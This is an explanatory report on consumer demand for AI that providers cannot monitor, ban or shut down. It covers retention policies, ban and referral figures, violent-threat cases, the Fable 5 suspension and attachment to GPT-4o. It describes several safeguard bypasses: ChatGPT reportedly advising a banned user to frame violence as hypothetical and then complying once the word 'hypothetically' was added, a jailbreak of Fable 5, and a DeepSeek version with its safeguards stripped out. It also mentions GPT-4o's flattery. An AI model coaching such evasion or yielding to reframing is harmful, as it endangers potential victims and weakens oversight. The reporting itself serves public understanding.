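# Consumer demand for AI that providers cannot revoke, and its effect on safety controls

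## What can an AI provider see, withdraw and switch off?

Unrevocable AI is artificial intelligence that a user can keep using no matter what its developer, a hosting company or a government does to the service. The best-known chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are revocable. They run in data centers. A user's request, called a prompt, travels over the internet to a server, where a model computes an answer, and only the answer is sent back. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells or gives users access to it. Every prompt and answer passes through machines the provider controls, so it can watch what people do with the model and stop them.

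This position gives a provider three powers. In misuse monitoring, software or people inspect prompts, answers and account activity to find harmful use. Revocation ends access for one user, one business customer or one country. Remote shutdown withdraws a model from everyone at once. Much AI policy implicitly relies on these provider-side controls. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of AI that runs on personal computers, Sokhansanj (2025) argued that most writing on AI policy assumes AI will run in data centers, where regulators can observe it to some extent.

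Customers who would like to be free of these controls want either privacy or independence from the provider, and a product can offer one without the other. A law firm may want privacy because a log of its prompts could expose what a client said in confidence. A company that has built its product on someone else's model may want independence because the provider could raise prices, change its terms or discontinue the service.

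### The path of one request

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes the safeguards that apply when someone asks ChatGPT a question such as how to make a toxin easier to produce. The model may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to. If it starts to answer, an activation classifier, which OpenAI uses in higher-risk cases, checks the model's internal calculations for patterns that tend to come before harmful text. If it finds a match, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, and then the text resumes or stops for good. Every conversation also goes through a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out messages on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, reads those messages and blocks any answer in a high-risk category.

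All of that happens while the user waits, but the provider can also check stored logs later. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection between their own software and the provider's servers. By default, OpenAI logs API traffic for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts and answers, as well as the classifiers' results for them.

Human reviewers check flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps for possible violence. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of activity over time, then dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a breach of the rules. For a serious breach, the company aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies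 the police if the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. It acts on reports from users and outsiders as well as automated flags, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

A provider can restrict an account without closing it. OpenAI may move an account to stricter settings, cut off only its help with advanced biology or cybersecurity, or ask the user to apply for a program for vetted professionals. A business that serves many people through the API can attach an identifier to each person, which lets OpenAI act against one of them without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI also restricts access to its advanced cybersecurity program in jurisdictions it considers high-risk. Resellers have the same power over their own customers. Under terms in force in mid-2025, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, emailed a customer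 after confirming abuse, usually allowed time to explain or fix the problem, and could then suspend or end access.

A provider can shut down a service remotely without acting on any individual request. On September 24, 2026, OpenAI shut down its Videos API, which other companies' software had used to generate video, and it no longer promises that customers can download what they made there. A provider can do this for commercial or safety reasons, and the effect on the customer is the same.

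The three controls need different amounts of information. A provider can shut down a model without knowing who uses it. To revoke the right account, it needs some evidence, and most of that evidence comes from monitoring. A service that gives up monitoring can therefore still ban people, but it loses much of its ability to tell whom to ban.

### How long providers keep conversations

How far back a provider can look depends on what it stores. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give the current storage terms for consumer chatbots. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the terms for businesses that use its strongest Claude models.

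| Service | Default | Shorter option | What the provider may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Whatever security or legal duties require |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | None beyond deletion | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; their safety scores: up to 7 years |
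| Gemini apps | 18 months, adjustable | 72 hours, for temporary chats or with the "Keep Activity" setting off | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years |
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs: up to 30 days | Zero data retention, with OpenAI's approval | Whatever the law or protection from harm requires |
| Claude's strongest models, business customers | At least 30 days | Zero data retention for eligible customers, for a limited time | Material under safety investigation or legal hold |

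Settings that appear to protect privacy mostly limit the use of chats for training and leave misuse monitoring in place. When "Keep Activity" is off, Google still uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Deleting a conversation does not remove the copy that a reviewer has already read.

### Five ways of delivering AI

The ordinary hosted service described so far is one of five arrangements. The second is a hosted service with no data retention, in which the provider discards the prompt and answer once it has returned the answer. Providers offer it to approved businesses, and under Anthropic's *API and data retention* no consumer plan qualifies. Filters still check each request on arrival, but the provider can no longer compare many requests with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why this loss matters.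 An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and an espionage or extortion campaign may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time.

For those reasons, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026, including when customers buy them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Requests to Claude Fable 5 returned an error if the business had not switched retention on. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept. By September 1, the company had announced a compromise, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches the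 data for patterns, and flags go to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the models with zero retention. OpenAI previewed a similar design in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its staff would see the category and severity of an alert but none of the content.

Zero data retention has exceptions at both companies. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a zero-retention agreement. Zero retention doesn't affect either company's power to revoke or shut down its AI.

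A sealed service is meant to prevent the provider from seeing any of the content. It processes conversations in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the server that the server's operator should not be able to read. The operator has no transcript to pass to a reviewer, but it still runs the machines and the accounts and can shut down either.

The other two arrangements depend on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-6 and Claude private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, noted that the strongest of these come from Chinese companies. A hosted open-weight model is one that a third company downloads and sells access to. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese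 model that made open weights famous in early 2025, needs several servers in its full form, but any company with the servers can offer it. Each host can log and filter traffic and ban customers, just as OpenAI can, but it cannot stop a banned customer from buying the same model elsewhere. The developer cannot recall the weights after release and can at most keep the next version closed.

Self-hosting means running the model on hardware the user controls. Sokhansanj explained that two techniques have made this practical on ordinary machines. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, in as few as 3 bits instead of 16 or 32, so the model takes up less memory and runs faster but loses some quality. A "mixture-of-experts" design uses only a fraction of the model's weights for any given input, so the rest can be kept in cheaper memory. Developers have also transferred some of the ability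 of large models to small ones that a home computer can run, by training the small models on the large models' output. Outsiders cannot observe how a self-hosted model is used without breaking into the machine. Someone who runs the weights on a rented server has less control because the server's owner can end the rental, though the same files will run on another server.

| Form of delivery | Misuse monitoring | Revocation | Remote shutdown | Who holds the control that is left |
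|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | The provider |
| Hosted service with no data retention | Weakens: checks on single requests remain, the stored record mostly goes | Keeps | Keeps | The provider; some customers take over the review of flags |
| Sealed service | Loses, except for any automated checks inside the sealed part | Keeps, with less evidence to act on | Keeps | The service's operator |
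| Hosted open-weight model | Keeps, if the host chooses to monitor | Weakens: the user can move to another host | Loses: a host can drop the model only from its own servers | Each host, over its own customers |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Loses | Loses | Loses | The user |

The services in the middle of this table do not guarantee both privacy and independence. A sealed service is private, but its operator can withdraw it at any time. A hosted open-weight model can be moved elsewhere, but the host may be reading the user's prompts. Only self-hosted AI escapes all three controls and is therefore fully unrevocable.

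Sellers can combine the forms. Maple, the service that Lee recommends to people who want to leave ChatGPT and Claude, runs open-weight models inside trusted execution environments. It has a paid plan at $20 a month and accepts Bitcoin. Customers get privacy from Maple itself and, because the models are available elsewhere, a fair amount of independence. Maple could still close an account, and the customer would then need another host that offers the same privacy, or a home computer powerful enough to run the models.

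### Refusals inside the model and controls around it

A chatbot may refuse a request because the developer trained the model to refuse it, or because of controls in the service around the model, such as filters, logs and account rules. Users can rarely tell which. When someone downloads the model's weights, the trained refusals come with them, but the service's controls remain on the provider's servers.

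OpenAI tests refusal training separately from the safeguards around it, and calls it one layer among several. In one test it removed those safeguards and ran a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. On high-risk biology, Astra withstood 97.3% of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 5.8%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attacking software had practiced on the older models, but it shows that trained refusals can fail badly against an attacker who has had time to prepare. When they do, a provider still has its filters and bans. It can also fix the weakness on its own servers for every user there, but the fix doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

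Service-level controls can also treat users differently, which weights alone cannot do because they provide no way to verify a user's identity. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw under standard settings, and 92% for security professionals whom OpenAI had vetted. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 is reserved for approved partners.

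In practice the layers overlap. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious set of refusals, which is stored in the model's weights, but the service turns it on only for accounts that OpenAI's monitoring has marked as risky. When Astra works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, another monitor checks its reasoning and actions. This monitor can halt the session if, for example, Astra starts making destructive changes that the user never requested. People who run a model at home have no such monitor unless they set one up.

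Any refusals trained into a model come with its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, including to remove the refusals. Customers don't have to do this themselves, because Maple offers a version of a DeepSeek model from which someone has already removed the cybersecurity safeguards.

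## How much misuse do these controls stop?

People who move from a hosted chatbot to a self-hosted model are no longer subject to the provider's monitoring, bans and police referrals. How much this reduces safety depends on how much misuse those controls were stopping, which is only partly known. Providers catch a lot of misuse, including by at least two men who had described plans to kill someone. OpenAI also banned a user who later killed eight people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much misuse it misses.

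### Bans, reports and referrals

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Earlier editions of the page listed 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition). Anthropic does not explain the 2026 increase on the page.

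Bans may have jumped because misuse grew, because Anthropic gained users, or because it got better at detecting rule-breaking. The bans also cover more than harmful use. In 2025 Anthropic named only breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 it also named breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on which regions may use Claude, so a ban for signing up from an unsupported country can count the same as a ban for writing malware. That wording was already in place when the total was 1.45 million bans, so it can't explain the jump by itself.

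Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the number appealed. A year later it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 11%. That was still only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and the bans that nobody appealed weren't necessarily correct. A fraudster with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may also switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

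OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts, but it lists the number of reports the company made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for material showing child sexual abuse. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. The gap may have more to do with how many people use each service, and how many images they upload, than with how well each company looks for this material.

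For other kinds of misuse, the providers mostly publish case studies. Four of the eight in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern covert influence operations, in which people hide who is behind a political campaign. Several others concern scams. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) describes one in which ChatGPT accounts wrote advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers then pressed the men to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI estimated that the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, which means that much of the harm occurred before OpenAI exposed it.

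Banning a user also does not undo the answers they have already received. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into hundreds of questions about biological weapons and poisons that ChatGPT users around the world had asked since the summer of 2025. Some of the answers were detailed enough for a person with high-school knowledge to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities.

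OpenAI now refers threats of violence to the police more readily. On October 30 it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or figures for an earlier quarter. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, so in urgent cases the first warning seems to come more often from OpenAI's monitoring than from the police. Anthropic also reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks in the autumn, one of them from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

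### Three threats of violence

The best-documented failure began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for discussions of gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. Its vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that this was because the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

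The user carried on with a second account. On February 10, 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Canadian police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

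OpenAI has confirmed the ban and the late discovery of the second account, but what that account contained is less certain. Mark Follman, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chats. He said the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained why the earlier messages had been flagged and advised presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical. He said it later refused to write a scenario about an attack on a college campus, then wrote one when the user added the word "hypothetically". The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources. OpenAI has declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

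O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the first account today, it would refer it to the police under its revised rules. A user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time before the company will act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over the missed warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

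In June 2025, long before the attack, monitoring flagged the person's account for human review from among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action, but the person regained access. Nobody can know whether a police visit would have prevented the killings. With a self-hosted model, no provider would have flagged the activity or been able to decide whether to alert the police.

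OpenAI did make the referral in a Florida case. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, and said he planned to wait for her in a gym parking lot. He claimed to have bought several guns, although his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI detected the messages, reviewed them and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. They arrested him. He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years of probation, two of them with electronic monitoring (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

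OpenAI cites a Brazilian arrest as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Over two months, a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo allegedly discussed with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put the arrest in June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI counted from July. His lawyer denies the charge and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators didn't receive replies that could show whether he was planning a crime or being led through a piece of fiction.

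In both arrests, the provider had a record that no one else had. It is harder to say how many deaths the referrals prevented, because some people who describe a killing to a chatbot would never carry it out, and after an arrest no one can find out whether the suspect would have.

### What the providers' counts leave out

The share of misuse that a provider stops is the number of misusing accounts it catches divided by the total number of misusing accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI publish partial figures for the accounts they catch and nothing about the ones they miss. Even if all 11.4 million of Anthropic's bans were justified, they would cover 99% of misusing accounts if the company missed 115,000 others, and half if it missed another 11.4 million. The ban count could rise because the company is catching a larger share of misusing accounts, or because misuse is growing faster than the bans.

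A provider could estimate how much misuse its filters miss by having staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations. That would mean reading the private chats of many innocent people, and it would work poorly for the worst harms because they are rare. If one conversation in a million involved a planned attack, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Staff time is also short. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

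Ban totals also count accounts rather than the people who cause harm, and those people can come back. Tumbler Ridge is the most serious example, but organized groups return too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that returned after an earlier disruption. Its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work, in which case a ban from one service would remove only one of their tools.

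No published study appears to measure displacement, meaning how many banned users give up, return under another name or take the same project to another model. The providers' reports show only that some return and that some use several models. To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow the same people across competing services, and they would lose track of anyone who switched to a self-hosted model. The case for provider-side controls depends on these missing figures. Each ban prevents harm if most banned users give up, but if most move to another model, a ban only delays them and perhaps gives the police a lead, and it becomes less useful as the alternatives improve.

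OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and is to cover the second half of 2026. Rijo noted that the company has not committed to publishing account bans or referrals by country, and that it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful enough to share.

### One message or a long record

Losing monitoring would affect some kinds of misuse more than others, because some harms show in a single message and others only in a pattern. Known images of child sexual abuse are the simplest to catch. Software converts each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already identified, without needing any history of the user. This method produced 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks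 for images not yet on any list. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct, which a reviewer usually has to recognize from a conversation. These figures depend partly on which offenses the software finds easily, so the low count does not show that grooming is rare.

| Misuse | What a check on one message can find | What needs a longer record |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | A match with a listed image | Nothing further |
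| Instructions for a weapon | A plain request, or a harmful answer | Repeated rewording after refusals |
| An attack on a person | An explicit threat | Signs of a real plan, such as a target's routine |
| Scams and influence operations | Little, because each text may look ordinary | Many accounts doing related work |
| Return after a ban | Usually nothing | A link between the old account and the new one |

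In the Florida case, a filter could have flagged a message about killing a woman by the end of the month, but a reviewer needed the man's notes on her habits and his plan for the parking lot to judge whether he meant it. The Indonesian dating scam would have been much harder to detect from single messages, since an advertisement for a fake dating service can read exactly like one for a real service.

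Filters on single messages are also easier to get around by rewording. If Follman's account is right, ChatGPT refused a request in the Tumbler Ridge chats, then answered it after the user added one word. A system that compared the two requests would have been more likely to detect that only the framing had changed. The same chats also contain an exception to the last row of the table. The user reportedly told ChatGPT about the earlier ban, so a check on that message alone might have exposed the second account.

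OpenAI has been extending its checks to cover longer stretches of conversation. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time. In October, the company said ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat with a user who keeps returning to the idea of hurting someone. That user can still open a new chat, and OpenAI will recognize the same fixation there only if it has kept some record of the first.

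## Why do people want AI that no provider can read or withdraw?

Some people want AI that no provider can read because records of their chats could end up in court. These records help providers spot dangerous users, but most belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Other people want AI that no provider can withdraw. They may depend on a service that could disappear, feel attached to a particular model, be tired of refusals, or work for an institution that won't let an outside company or government decide what it can do. A service that keeps chats secret does little for these customers, who mostly want independence rather than privacy.

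### Privacy from courts and companies

Chatbot logs are still rarely used as evidence. The Washington Post found them cited in 12 court cases over two years, according to Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the content of more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the same period of 2024. That is a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of users, but someone typing a confession or a business secret can't know in advance whether a lawyer will ask for their chats.

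Investigators get some of this evidence from users rather than from the provider. In one case Malwarebytes describes, a student who had damaged 17 parked cars on campus asked ChatGPT if anyone would find out, and later let the police search his phone. In United States v. Heppner, a fraud case, the former chair of a public company discussed his legal strategy with Claude after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents obtained records of the chats when they seized his documents and devices, according to Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026).

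Heppner argued that attorney-client privilege protected the chats. In February 2026 the court disagreed, because he had not been talking to his lawyer and because chats with a public AI service were not confidential (Jones Day, 2026). The court relied partly on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) suggests that a business contract with stronger confidentiality terms might change the result, though no court has tested this. The law is unsettled for consumers too. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a civil case described by the law firm Steptoe, a person without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare for litigation. The court held that the material stayed protected because using the chatbot was unlikely to put it in the opponent's hands.

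A service that kept chats unreadable to its provider would not have kept Heppner's from the FBI, since the agents got them from him rather than the provider. It might have strengthened his claim that the chats were confidential, but he would probably still have lost because Claude is not a lawyer.

Provider logs matter more when a court wants records from many people at once. In 2025 the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement obtained an order that made the company keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities, were exempt. OpenAI's duty to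 keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to preserve what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The publishers also wanted to see users' conversations. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for 20 million chat logs and rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade its users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The logs were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample could therefore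 include a person's chats even if they had nothing to do with the dispute. In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Surveys show that distrust is common. *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected AI to make it more secure. About six in ten had little confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) found that half of adults never use chatbots. Of those non-users, 54%, or just over a quarter of all adults, called concern about their personal information a major reason. But people could give several reasons,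 and 60% of non-users said a lack of interest was a major one, so a more private chatbot would win over only some of them.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data and 39% did not trust them at all. DuckDuckGo offers a private AI chat service, so it has an interest in that result. The survey's more useful finding may be that only a quarter of respondents knew that the authorities can subpoena chats, even though about a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors.

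This motive gives customers a reason to object to misuse monitoring, especially its storage and human review, but not to bans or shutdowns. Monitoring with shorter retention and fewer reviewers would satisfy people who mainly distrust the company's staff, but not people who fear the courts, because a judge can override a deletion policy. A judge can't obtain a chat that the provider never stored, which is why the 2025 order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. The software developer Simon Willison predicted at the time that other API customers might move to providers whose retention promises the order could not override.

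### Continuity and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

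Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, citing only a threat to national security. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m., but older Claude models kept working.

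The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller public account the next day. He said the bypass gave users of the consumer model access to Mythos's hacking abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos.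 Anthropic said officials had never raised this when they discussed the bypass.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, describing the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight tested on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce it. Anthropic ran those tests itself, in response to a claim against it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. None of this settles whether a foreign intelligence service was trying to use the models, and the government has published no evidence on that point.

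On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted organizations from the controls on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and customers began regaining access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that other departments had not reviewed it.

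The government's legal authority for the order is uncertain. For years the Commerce Department had not treated remote use of software as an export unless technology or source code changed hands. The order reversed that approach for one company's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

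How quickly customers lost access mattered more to them than why. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their sales tools, coding software and customer systems for anything that called the suspended models, including connections that automatically used the newest model. Companies could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but some would first have to check whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed it.

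The order called for revoking one group's access, but it led to a remote shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not tell who belonged to that group. Had the company verified every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. That would have required it to collect more personal information, which customers who want privacy would resist, and it would not have helped customers abroad.

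Advance notice and a tested backup model would satisfy many businesses that fear disruption, because they can tolerate some loss of quality as long as they have a model that works. But a provider can't promise that a government will give notice. Anthropic complied with the order within hours even though it disagreed with it. A sealed service that relied on Fable would also have gone down. Companies that need guaranteed access have to hold the weights themselves or use an open-weight model that several hosts offer in more than one country.

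### Attachment to one model

Providers also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons, and a backup may not help users who want the old model itself. GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

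Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts that used the hashtag #Keep4o during the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and two-thirds mentioned neither. One creative professional called losing the model without notice a huge blow to business. Other posts objected to the lack of choice, and posts that described the change as forced were more likely to mention users' rights.

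The protest was loud given how few people still used GPT-4o. Shortly before the model's final retirement, OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users used it daily, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the users who regained access to the model in August had wanted more time to move their work to newer models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

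Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest over GPT-4o also covered changes OpenAI made while the model was still available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use it through the API, but four days later OpenAI removed the API version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024.

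A provider can upset attached users by removing a feature, without withdrawing a whole model. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers AI companions, removed erotic roleplay because of concerns about children. Companions that had gone along with sexual conversation now replied, "let's change the subject." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated the sudden change as a natural experiment and attributes users' mourning to a sense that their companion was no longer the same individual. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), citing that research, reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts in Replika's Reddit community. That share is still small, and people who post there are probably more attached than most users. After the outcry the company restored some of the roleplay for paying customers, according to *AI Gossip* (2025).

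Users who are attached to a model object when its provider remotely shuts down the model or one of its features. A more gradual shutdown would satisfy many people who use the model for work, because they mainly need time to adapt. It would help less for people who regard the model as a companion, because they would still lose it. They would need the weights of the model they already know, which only its developer can release, because another company's open-weight model would not replace it.

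Giving users GPT-4o's weights would also preserve some behavior that OpenAI had tried to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and it later described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o because of behavior that OpenAI considered a safety problem. Fortune reported that users complained about the guardrails in newer models, which discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

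### Freedom from refusals

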